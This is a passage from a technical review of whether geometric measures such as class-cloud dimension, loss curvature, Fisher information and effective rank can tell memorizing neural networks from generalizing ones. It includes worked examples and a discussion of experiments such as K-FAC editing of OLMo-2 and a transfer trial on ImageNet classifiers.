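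In the grokking experiments, N_crit and the other cloud measures changed in nearly the same way on training and test data, while training and test accuracy often moved in opposite directions. Chou and colleagues see this as a reason to trust the cloud measures for monitoring training. But all the labels in those experiments were correct. In the VGG-16 network trained with shuffled labels, clouds grouped by the labels used in training became easier to separate in the last layers, while those grouped by the true labels became harder to separate.

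## Curvature of the loss around memorized and shared structure

Class clouds show how a network arranges its inputs, but not which weights it relies on. Curvature can help identify those weights because it measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. If stored examples and general rules depend on different weights, the loss should curve differently along the weight directions used for each.

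### Curvature and the Fisher information

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum, moving the weights a small distance t in a direction v of length 1 raises the loss by about ½t² · vᵀHv, where vᵀHv is the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and the trace is the sum of the curvatures over all independent directions. A solution is flat if these numbers are small.

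For classifiers and language models, researchers often use the Fisher information matrix instead, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to a change in the weights:

F = average over inputs x of Σ_c p(c | x) · s_c s_cᵀ.

Here p(c | x) is the predicted probability of class c, and s_c is the gradient of its logarithm. With cross-entropy loss, F and H are equal when the predictions match the training labels exactly. Computing F requires inputs but no labels, and its curvatures are never negative.

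Confidence also affects curvature. Suppose a network has a single weight w and gives the right class the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The loss around a very confident network is therefore flat, whether the network has learned a rule or stored the answers.

### Flatness and rescaling

If a ReLU unit has incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, both equal to 1, its squared error on a single training example with input 1 and target 1 is (aw − 1)². The curvature of this error is 2a² with respect to w and 2w² with respect to a. If w grows to 10 and a shrinks to 0.1, the function stays the same, but the sum of the two curvatures rises from 4 to about 200. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this kind of rescaling to show that several measures of flatness can change greatly without any change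 in generalization.

Relative flatness corrects for this by multiplying the curvature of a layer by the size of its weights. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) defines it as

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ · Tr(Hₛ,ₛ′),

where wₛ is the row of weights leading to output s, Hₛ,ₛ′ contains the second derivatives with respect to rows s and s′, and the sum runs over all pairs of rows. Despite the name, a high κ means a sharp solution. For the outgoing weight in the example, κ is a² · 2w², which is 2 both before and after rescaling.

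The local learning coefficient, from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, is defined by volume instead of second derivatives. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero, and the exponent λ is the coefficient. For one weight with loss w², the loss is within ε of the minimum when |w| ≤ √ε, so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, λ is 1/4, and for a weight that has no effect it is 0. The Hessian at the minimum is zero in both of the last two cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

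Rescaling leaves λ unchanged, and a low value means the data constrain few directions. But λ doesn't necessarily identify memorization, because a linear model that exactly fits T independent examples has λ = T/2 whether their labels are correct or random.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier studies associated memorized examples with high curvature. This makes sense if a network needs precise weights to recognize a stored example, so that small changes to them spoil the answer. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) instead associates memorization with the directions of lowest curvature. The findings are compatible because the earlier studies measured curvature for one example at a time, while this paper averages it over many.

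Suppose we average over 1,000 examples:

| What the direction serves | Examples that use it | Curvature in each of them | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared structure | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One stored example | 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| A stored passage that occurs 20 times | 20 | 100 | 2 |
| A rarely needed skill | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

The direction for the single stored example is 100 times sharper than the shared direction when measured on that example, but ten times flatter on average. Dilution describes the effect of averaging on such directions better than Merullo and colleagues' phrase "largely cancel", because no example contributes negative curvature to the Fisher matrix.

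The last two rows are a problem for any test based on average curvature, because a memorized passage that occurs often enough looks like shared structure, and a general skill that few examples need looks like memorization.

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) describes two small ReLU networks whose loss curvature can be calculated. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and the correct output is the product of the first two entries. The memorizing network has one hidden unit per training example, and each unit responds only to its own example. The generalizing network can use just four units, one for each combination of the first two entries. Both fit the training data perfectly, and Harwani proves that the traces of their Hessians are equal if the units have the same scale.

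For 1,000 examples with 20 entries each, a scale of 1, and half the average squared error as the loss, the trace is 22 in both networks, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The memorizing network has equal curvature in 1,000 directions, 0.022 in each. The generalizing network has four directions with a curvature of about 1 and 72 more with about 0.25 on average. The memorizing network is therefore flatter if we compare only the sharpest direction in each.

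Part of the apparent contradiction also comes from mixing curvature with respect to the weights and curvature with respect to the input. Two of the studies that Merullo and colleagues cite for the sharpness of memorized examples changed the input and kept the weights fixed. Sule and colleagues did the same for diffusion models.

### Splitting a weight matrix by curvature

A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so its Fisher matrix has a trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces the Fisher matrix with two matrices of a million entries each. It relies on the fact that, for one example, the gradient of a weight matrix W is the product gaᵀ, where a is the vector of activations entering W and g is the gradient at its output.

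Merullo and colleagues applied K-FAC to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights and public training data. They worked on its MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text from the training mixtures through the model and recorded a and g at each position. To compute g, they sampled the next token from the model's own predictions.
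2. They averaged aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and ggᵀ to get a matrix G.
3. They computed the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues αⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues γᵢ. Each pair gives a component uᵢvⱼᵀ, which has the same shape as W and an estimated curvature of γᵢαⱼ.
4. They wrote W as a weighted sum of these components, with the coefficients uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. To edit the model, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the other coefficients to zero.

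For example, if A has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and G has eigenvalues 3 and 0.5, the four components have curvatures of 12, 3, 2 and 0.5. The first accounts for 69% of the total, so the edit removes the other three.

K-FAC averages a and g separately, as if they were independent, so its eigenvalues are only approximate. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a correction, EK-FAC, that re-estimates the curvature of each component with one more pass over the data. K-FAC's error can be large when certain activations and gradients always occur together. Suppose there are two examples, one where only the first activation and the first output's gradient are nonzero, and another where only the second of each is. If the nonzero values are all 1, the true curvature is 1/2 for these two pairings and 0 for the crossed ones, but K-FAC gives 1/4 to all four. Stored examples may be especially prone to this error,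 because each one may depend on an unusual combination of activations and gradients.

### Recitation before and after the edit

Merullo and colleagues first tested whether memorized text uses the low-curvature directions more than other text does. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly. At the input of one late MLP layer, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text. The 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. Between these two groups, the relative response to memorized text fell as curvature rose.

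The differences are consistent but modest, so these directions are not exclusive to memorized text. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet with 10% random labels showed a larger difference. In the last layer, the top 10% of directions responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labelled images as to memorized ones. Stronger weight decay usually widened the difference.

The edit changed three layers near the end of the language model. The team compared it with two alternatives. The first, which uses no data, removes the weakest directions of the weight matrices according to their singular value decomposition (SVD). The second, BalancedSubnet, uses a list of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to switch off.

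| | Original | K-FAC | SVD | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

None of the methods were tuned on the quotations, which makes them the better test of whether an edit affects memorization in general. K-FAC did far better on them than BalancedSubnet, but plain SVD did almost as well as K-FAC, so the results on this model are weak evidence that curvature itself matters. The evidence is stronger in a smaller version of the model, where K-FAC left 27.7% of the quotations intact and SVD left 39.6%. The K-FAC edit also relied on some labels, because the team used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

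The vision transformer gives clearer evidence because its memorized labels were wrong. The K-FAC edit cut the share of mislabelled training images that received their memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share that received their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. SVD removed just as many memorized labels but raised the true-label share to only 58.9%. K-FAC also raised validation accuracy from 67.0% to 71.7%, while a network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%.

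The edited language model could still reproduce some of the memorized text. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed the memorized text completely, and they expect further training to bring some of it back.

### The damage to arithmetic and facts

The edit also affected tasks that don't involve reciting text, to very different degrees:

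| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original model and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On a harder set of exam questions, its accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science. Its accuracy in evaluating expressions of "true", "false", "and" and "or" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

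The model lost more accuracy on rarer kinds of fact. Its accuracy fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies, but only slightly on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city. This fits the averaging argument, because the directions used for a fact have higher average curvature when the text uses that fact frequently.

These results don't support a clean division into memorizing and generalizing weights. A model that correctly solves new arithmetic problems is generalizing, at least under the definition used here, even if it relies on stored sums. The edit removed something that this ability needs. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorized the arithmetic or calculates it using precise directions that few other tasks share. In either case, low average curvature indicates that the sampled text seldom depends on a direction, but that direction may still be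 useful for new inputs.

Computing A and G from text full of arithmetic would be a good test of this. If the second explanation is right, the arithmetic directions should move up the spectrum and survive the edit. A direction can be safe to change for one dataset but essential for another, and *CurvDelta* (2026) already uses curvature in this relative way. It computes K-FAC on data where the editor wants to preserve the model's behaviour, then confines changes to the low-curvature directions.

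### Random images and wrong labels

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the same idea without the K-FAC approximation. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and computed the exact Fisher matrix of each layer. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights along the k sharpest directions.

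In the first experiment, the training set included 500 added images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize. When about 45 directions were kept in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary training and test images was close to its maximum, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it had learned for them. In the last layer, accuracy on all three groups rose together as more directions were kept.

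Networks may separate noise images from photographs in the first layer because the two look so different that some directions there respond only to noise. A direction can also be necessary for recalling an example even if the network stores its label elsewhere. Either explanation would be consistent with Stephenson and colleagues' finding that networks memorize shuffled labels mainly in late layers.

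In the second experiment, the images were ordinary photographs, but 10% of the training labels were wrong. Here it mattered which images Bernstein and colleagues used to compute the Fisher matrix:

| Part of the network | Only correctly labelled images | Sample of all training images |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Partial separation | Partial separation |
| Third-to-last layer | Clear separation | Weaker separation |
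| All layers together | Separation | Almost none |

When the separation worked, the network also gave many mislabelled images their true label. The team measured how much each example contributed to each direction in the first layer. In the first network, ordinary images dominated the sharp directions and noise images dominated the flat ones. In the second network, correctly and wrongly labelled images contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum. This makes sense because a mislabelled photograph of a cat still resembles other cats. Also, when 100 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, any direction the mislabelled ones share is diluted only tenfold.

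The need for clean data limits the method's use as a detector, because choosing correctly labelled images requires already knowing which labels the network had to memorize. The Fisher matrix doesn't use labels, so new unlabelled images from the same source might work instead, but this experiment didn't test that. Clean data may not always be necessary. Merullo and colleagues' edit to their vision transformer worked well using 10,000 training images. About 1,000 of those images had random labels, unless they were filtered out first.

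Bernstein and colleagues also tested the assumption that each stored example has its own directions. They computed the Fisher matrix for one image and removed its nine sharpest directions from the network. When the image was a mislabelled photograph, this barely affected the other memorized labels. But removing the directions of one noise image reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, and barely affected ordinary images. The noise images therefore share some of their directions, and the simple averaging argument doesn't fully describe them.

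Removing low-curvature directions restored some lost generalization in a small transformer. The model had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to do this for new rules, then increasingly memorized the rules in its training set. Keeping only the sharpest directions of one MLP layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. Doing the same to any other layer worsened performance on both new and training rules.

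A linear model of theirs helps explain why such an edit can also do damage. Its inputs contain informative features and "barcode" features, which are random numbers that identify an example but say nothing about the right answer. The model uses the barcodes to fit wrong labels. If there are d barcode features, r informative ones and n examples, deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

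S · d / (n − r − d − 1),

where S is the total variance of the label noise. With one informative feature, 100 barcode features, 1,000 examples and 10% flipped labels of size 1, S is 0.36 and the improvement is 0.04.

This assumes that we know which features are barcodes. An edit based on curvature has to infer this, and succeeds only if an informative feature's variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), when each barcode feature has variance 1. This threshold is about 1.32 in the example. The directions of weaker informative features mix with those of the barcodes, so removing the flat directions also removes useful information. The loss of arithmetic in OLMo-2 could be a case of this, though a language model is much more complicated.

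### Whether flatness is necessary

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) ask whether flatness and tight clustering of each class's representations are each necessary for generalization. They first observed both properties in a transformer that grokked modular arithmetic. The training clusters began to tighten while the network was still memorizing, but relative flatness improved sharply only around the start of generalization. They then tried to suppress each property separately on ordinary image and text tasks instead of the grokking task.

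To suppress collapse, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and rewarded it for a large spread within classes relative to the distance between class centres. The clouds became looser, but validation accuracy stayed at about 78% and κ stayed low. This is good evidence that generalization doesn't require tight training clouds. However, a reward ten times stronger made training unstable, and when they also used randomly cropped and flipped images, the reward no longer loosened the clouds.

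To suppress flatness, they rewarded the network for a high value of a simpler quantity that is never smaller than κ:

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²),

averaged over the training examples. W contains the output weights, h is the last hidden vector and p is the list of predicted probabilities. The networks still fitted their training data but did worse on new data:

| Network and dataset | Normal training | Rewarded for sharpness |
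|---|---|---|
| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet-100 | 43% | 38% |
| TinyBERT on SST-5 (movie reviews) | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2 on SST-5 | 45% | 37% |

After the team removed the reward, accuracy returned to about its normal level and the networks became flat again. But the team raised the learning rate and added weight decay at the same time, so removing the reward may not be the only cause of the recovery.

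These experiments don't establish that flatness is necessary for generalization, because some sharp networks still generalized. The sharp CIFAR-10 network classified 60% of new images correctly, where chance is 10%. In a run with a reward one tenth as strong, the network stayed sharp and came close to the normal accuracy. In another run, with a tighter limit on the weights, a sharp network reached 75%. The results show that strongly rewarding this quantity harms generalization, but the reward also favours large weights and uncertain predictions, which could do harm in other ways. In parts of the paper, Han and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "potentially necessary".

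Flatness is not sufficient either. Han and colleagues prove that, once the training clouds have collapsed, κ falls towards zero as the output weights grow. For ten classes with centres at distance 1 from their common mean, their upper bound on κ is about 1.5 when the scale of the output weights is 10, and less than 0.0001 when it is 20. The proof does not use new examples, and training clouds can also collapse on random labels, so a network that has only memorized can have a very low κ. Han and colleagues accept that flatness is informative only if the training features are representative of new data.

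Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a further problem with the rewarded quantity. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every class leaves all predictions unchanged, because softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on differences between scores. If two classes have output weights 1 and −1, ‖W‖² is 2. Adding 10 to both weights makes them 11 and 9, which raises ‖W‖² to 202. The exact κ doesn't change, but the rewarded quantity grows a hundredfold.

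In the trained CIFAR-10 networks that Opazo examined, this inflated the quantity by only about 10%, so it may matter little for measurement. It matters more when the quantity is a training goal, because the network can increase it without becoming sharper. Across Opazo's five runs of the CIFAR-10 experiment, the reward lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points. No run both memorized the training set and fell ten points behind on new images, so none showed the full pattern of grokking. Three runs did only the first, and two did only the second. The results on modular addition were inconclusive.

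Harwani tested flatness on modular addition from the other side, by training networks to be flat. The method was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which at each step looks for a nearby point with higher loss and uses the gradient there. The results for one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 include the quantity from Han and colleagues in the last column:

| Training | Runs that generalized | Largest curvature | Rewarded quantity |
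|---|---|---|---|
| Neither SAM nor weight decay | 0 of 5 | 0.002 | 48 |
| SAM | 0 of 5 | 0.0002 | 2.7 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 0.05 | 9.2 |
| SAM and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 1.2 | 1,599 |

The sharpest networks generalized, while the flattest did not. Across all settings, none of the 180 networks trained with SAM alone reached the 99% accuracy that Harwani required, while 99% of those trained with weight decay did. The failed networks still averaged between 30% and 45% accuracy on new sums, so they had probably learned more than a lookup table. Some of their flatness may come from confident predictions, since nothing stopped their weights from growing. Even so, flatness is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues for judging sharpness against the complexity of the function a network has to learn, instead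 of treating flatness as good in itself.

When Harwani combined SAM with weight decay, networks generalized in as few as a quarter of the training epochs, though each step requires two gradients instead of one. Harwani attributes this to SAM making memorizing solutions unstable at curvatures that ordinary gradient descent tolerates. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at a solution whose largest curvature is below 20, and a typical SAM setting lowers this limit to 10. But in Harwani's pair of networks, the generalizing one has the sharper direction, so if both have the same scale, SAM would drive training away from the general solution first.

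## Could a geometric signature serve as a practical test?

In Harwani's experiments on modular addition, the flattest networks failed to generalize, so low curvature alone can't show how a finished network solves its task. For any signature to work as a practical test, four things would have to be true:

1. The signature differs reliably between networks that memorize and networks that generalize.
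2. Someone can compute it without already knowing how the network solves the task.
3. A threshold found on some networks also works for new tasks and architectures.
4. The result adds something to accuracy on held-out examples.

The comparison with held-out accuracy is easy to forget. Even a signature that is reliable, easy to compute and portable could be a roundabout way to learn what could be learned by measuring accuracy on a few thousand held-out examples.

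### Ranking thousands of networks

Large comparisons of generalization measures began with *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying seven training choices, including width, depth and learning rate. They then checked whether each of more than 40 measures ranked the networks by how much worse they did on test data than on training data. Sharpness measures did best. Many norms did badly, and one, the product of the layers' largest singular values, tended to rank the networks in reverse.

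A measure can do well in such a comparison simply because it tracks network depth. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflected only depth, and was otherwise random, would reach a rank correlation of 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single training choice and averaged the results, which lowered this measure's score to 0.11.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging results over different kinds of change, because a measure that is right on average can be wrong every time for one kind. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks and looked for the kind of change whose effect each measure predicted worst. Every measure got at least one kind completely wrong, though most correctly predicted the effect of more training data. For a practical test, the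 worst case matters more than the average, because someone testing a new network can't know which kind of case it is.

Small changes in training can also change a measure without changing the network's performance much. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 networks on small images of clothing and computed the path norm. This norm multiplies the squared weights along every path from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Rescaling neighbouring layers leaves it unchanged, so it avoids a main weakness of the ordinary weight norm. With one common optimizer, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another optimizer at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and moved up and down. With the second optimizer at a tenth of that learning rate, it was above 100,000. Test error was similar in all three cases.

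The same change in learning rate reversed how the path norm responded to wrong labels, which matters most for a test of memorization. Zhang and Louis found one measure that followed the difficulty of the data well, a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training set. But the bound doesn't use the trained weights, so it gives the same value to any two networks with the same architecture and training data, even if only one of them has memorized.

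The latest comparison is more encouraging. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept sharpness and complexity as separate measures. They predicted that if one network was both flatter and simpler than another, it would have the smaller gap between test and training loss, and they counted how often this prediction failed. They made no prediction when the two measures disagreed.

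They measured sharpness by changing each weight randomly, typically by about half its size, and recording the rise in loss. For simplicity they tried the weight norm and a "function norm", which is the overall size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of inputs. The table shows how often the prediction was wrong:

| Networks compared | With weight norm | With function norm |
|---|---|---|
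| ResNet18 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without normalization layers | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Several architectures pooled | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Several architectures and optimizers pooled | 27.0% | 6.6% |
| WideResNet without normalization layers | 40.0% | 31.3% |

The large changes to the weights mattered. In the ResNet18 without normalization layers, the usual curvature at a single point, paired with the weight norm, was wrong 49.5% of the time. No pair of measures worked well for the WideResNet without normalization layers.

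The function norm may track the generalization gap partly because both depend on how confident a network is. The gap is the difference between test and training loss, and loss depends on confidence as well as on mistakes. Suppose a network with two classes gets every training example right by a margin of 5 and 10% of test examples wrong by a margin of 1. Its test loss exceeds its training loss by about 0.13. If we multiply all its scores by 10, the gap rises to about 1.0 and the function norm grows tenfold, but the network makes the same mistakes.

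Ranking networks is also easier than classifying them. Nearly all the networks in these comparisons were trained on correct labels and generalized to some degree, so a measure could rank them perfectly without showing the value at which memorization begins.

### What one has to know first

Many signatures require information that the test is supposed to supply. Nanda and colleagues followed grokking with losses that require the key frequencies of the finished circuit. Golwala's distance ratio requires labelled held-out examples. The Fisher matrix separated wrong labels best when Bernstein and colleagues computed it on images they knew were correctly labelled.

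Some measures need much less. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the effective dimension of hidden vectors without any labels. With λᵢ for the variance along each principal direction, it is

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

which is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Across 52 image classifiers, a higher effective dimension in the last layer went with higher accuracy on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.67 after correcting for the number of weights.

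Yadav also found that more accurate classifiers compressed more from the first layer to the last, as measured by the logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's dimension to the first layer's. This fits the first result, that accurate networks have a higher dimension at the end, only if those networks start from a much higher dimension. Across 15 language models that Yadav tested on sorting news articles by topic, the correlation between this log ratio and the quality of the representation was positive (0.69) instead of negative. If the ratio was defined the same way there, language models that compressed less did better.

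The measures that need the least information also tend to be the least specific. Effective dimension depends only on the hidden vectors, and in the small network at the start, the same hidden vectors could support either ordered or shuffled answers. Maximal data dimensionality has the same limitation, and its value was nearly equal in random and trained networks. A label-free measure can still correlate usefully with accuracy, but concluding that a network has memorized would take further evidence.

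### A field trial on pretrained image classifiers

Chou and colleagues ran the fullest practical trial so far in the 2026 study that also gave the formula for N_crit. They wanted to predict how well a classifier's representation would work for new classes, using only data of the kind it had trained on.

They first looked for markers in small networks. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with different optimizers, learning rates and amounts of weight decay, keeping training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on it for classes it had never seen. Networks with almost the same test accuracy differed widely on the new classes, and those whose class clouds had a low effective dimension D and a low utility Ψ did worse. Unlike Yadav's measure, D here describes the spread within each class. The markers worked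 about as well on training images as on test images, so measuring them did not require held-out data.

The trial used 20 architectures from a public library, each with two sets of weights, the newer of which was always more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues predicted that whichever set had clearly higher D and Ψ would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made no prediction if the two markers disagreed or if the differences between the sets were within the measurement error.

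In one network, RegNet Y 1.6GF, the older weights had a D of 11.1 and the newer ones 8.6. The newer weights did better on ImageNet (80.9% vs. 78.0%), but the older ones did better on car models (53.9% vs. 40.6%) and aircraft (42.8% vs. 25.9%).

The markers gave a prediction for 14 of the 20 architectures, and 92 of the resulting 126 comparisons (73%) came out as predicted. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in about a third of the same 126 comparisons, and in 37% of cases across all 20 architectures.

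ImageNet accuracy is a weak baseline here because it was right in well under 50% of the comparisons. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, so their whole advantage over this rule comes from WideResNet-50-2, where they favoured the newer weights. Those weights did better on eight of the nine datasets. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to one family, RegNet, so the 126 comparisons are far from independent.

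Nobody could have known before the trial that the older weights would usually do better, and the rule can't be used to choose between two sets of weights of the same age. The trial is good evidence that class clouds contain information about transfer that ImageNet accuracy misses, but weaker evidence for this particular pair of markers. Other geometric markers, including the degree of neural collapse, were right 62% to 76% of the time.

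The predictions were correct in only one of nine cases for ViT-H and four of nine for ViT-L, the two largest vision transformers. Without the three vision transformers, the success rate would have been 81%. The comparison was also different for these networks. The "older" version had trained only its output layer on ImageNet, on top of a network that had learned from other images, while the "newer" version had continued training the whole network on ImageNet. This extra training shrank the clouds but also improved ViT-L's accuracy on aircraft from 45% to 56%. Whether low dimension is a bad sign may therefore depend on the training recipe that produced it.

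The trial also doesn't support a universal threshold. The newer MobileNet weights had a D of 10.1 and did worse than the older ones on seven of nine datasets, while the older ResNet-152 weights had a D of 9.5 and did better than the newer ones on seven of nine. The markers are useful only for comparing two versions of the same architecture. The advantage of the better weights also faded when the researchers retrained whole networks on flowers or cars, with both sets ending at similar accuracy.

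Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of how well a network would perform on corrupted images, such as those with added noise or fog, although it did not always work. Corruption leaves the classes the same, and the clouds' dimension did not reliably predict which network would perform better.

### Why tight class clouds became a bad sign

In earlier experiments, class clouds became smaller and lower-dimensional as networks generalized. The field trial found the opposite because it tested networks on new classes. Performance on new classes may depend on differences within a class that are lost when its cloud is tight.

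Suppose a hidden vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the trained class. The second is c or −c depending on texture, which is irrelevant to that class. Both also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A readout of the trained class is almost always right, whatever c is. A readout of texture is almost always right if c is 1, but right only 84% of the time if c is 0.1, and 58% if c is 0.02. Shrinking c therefore makes the vectors in each class cluster more tightly and leaves test accuracy unchanged, but makes the network less useful for tasks that depend on texture.

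A low utility Ψ is a sign of this kind of excess compression. Chou and colleagues suggest that such networks have specialized too much, relying on a small set of features that suit the classes they were trained on.

Higher dimension is not always better, however, since random networks have clouds of very high dimension and classify badly. The team's rule therefore applies only to networks that already have similar accuracy on the original task. During training, falling dimension may first mean that a network is learning its classes and later that it is discarding too much information, and a single measurement can't show which is happening.

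The trial also did not test memorization as defined here, because it used the markers to compare how well the ImageNet networks' representations worked for other sources and other classes. All of these networks classified between 74% and 89% of new ImageNet images correctly, so they had generalized to new examples from the same source.

### What training does to language models

For language models, the best evidence comes from tracking the geometry through training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied two families of models, Pythia and OLMo, with up to 12 billion weights. They computed the effective rank, the entropy-based count of directions in use, from the last token's hidden vector in each of many texts. While the loss fell steadily during training, the effective rank dropped at the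 very start, rose by a factor of two to three, then fell again.

Li and colleagues associate the rise in rank with memorization and the later fall with generalization. To measure memorization, they compared the model's probabilities with those of a program that finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also appears in the training data and counts what came next there. Agreement with this program increased while the rank was rising and peaked near the end of that phase. Accuracy on trivia questions rose mostly later, while the rank was falling.

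This is much weaker memorization than storing a document, since the matching stretch was at most five tokens long in about 89% of cases. Knowing which word usually follows a short phrase helps with new text from the same source, so under the definitions used here it counts as generalization, though shallow. The phases may therefore separate short-range from long-range knowledge rather than memorization from generalization.

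The team's simplified model supports the same conclusion. It shows all three phases when some tokens are much more common than others and the hidden layer has fewer dimensions than there are tokens. If either condition is missing, the final compression disappears. Neither condition involves storing individual examples. A model can also still depend on its weaker directions after compression. Keeping only the ten strongest directions of Pythia-1B reduced its accuracy on science questions from 84% to 23%, while removing only those ten left it at 85%.

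In later training stages, the rank rose when a model learned from example answers or from pairs of better and worse answers, and it fell when training rewarded answers that a program could check. In related experiments with example answers, models with more pretraining fitted the new data better but did worse on a different dataset. After training with rewards, the model solved more mathematics problems within 16 attempts but fewer within 256, probably because its answers had become less varied. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

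*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) used artificial languages, where the researchers could separate memorization from generalization exactly. In one language, any of the 50 words in class M could precede any of the 50 words in class N, and any word in class P could precede any word in class Q. The researchers drew a line in embedding space from the centre of class M to the centre of class P, then fed the model points on this line as if the points were words.

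Within a few hundred training steps, the model predicted N words from points near the M end and Q words from points near the P end, with a smooth transition between. The model had organized regions of space that contained no actual word. In the largest model, this structure later disappeared. After 500,000 steps, that model no longer predicted an N word even from the exact centre of the M words, although it usually still did from real M words. Wang and colleagues describe this as a drift from global structure to structure around individual data points.

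A second language had an exact threshold for memorization. Each sentence had six words, with ten choices for each word and two possible word orders, so there were two million grammatical sentences. A model that knew the grammar perfectly but knew nothing about the training set would need log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.9 bits to encode any one of them. If a model needs fewer bits for a training sentence, the difference must come from memorization. Early in training, the number of bits needed for training sentences and new sentences fell together towards this value. In the larger models, the number then fell below it for training sentences and rose for new ones.

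Here the models generalized first and memorized later, the reverse of grokking. The category rule was easy to learn, the models had no weight decay, and training lasted far longer than was useful. In the first language, 500,000 steps amounted to about 4,000 passes through the training data. This makes the late phase a poor guide to large language models, which see most of their text far fewer times. Calculating the threshold also requires knowing the grammar, and nobody has a complete grammar of English.

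The direction of change in dimension therefore has no single meaning:

| Study | What the dimension describes | What went with better results |
|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and colleagues | Test images within each class | Lower dimension, on the trained classes |
| Chou and colleagues | Images within each class | Higher dimension, on new classes |
| Yadav | All images together | Higher dimension in the last layer |
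| Li and colleagues | Last tokens of many texts | Falling dimension late in pretraining |

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. If ten classes have collapsed to ten evenly spread points, the dimension within each class is 0, but the effective dimension of all the hidden vectors together is 9. The same network would look fully compressed by the first measure but not by the second.

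### Where held-out accuracy is not enough

Held-out accuracy is a hard standard to beat. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that it gives a sharp estimate of the error rate but does not explain why the network generalizes. Many users need only the estimate, but in three situations it is misleading or irrelevant.

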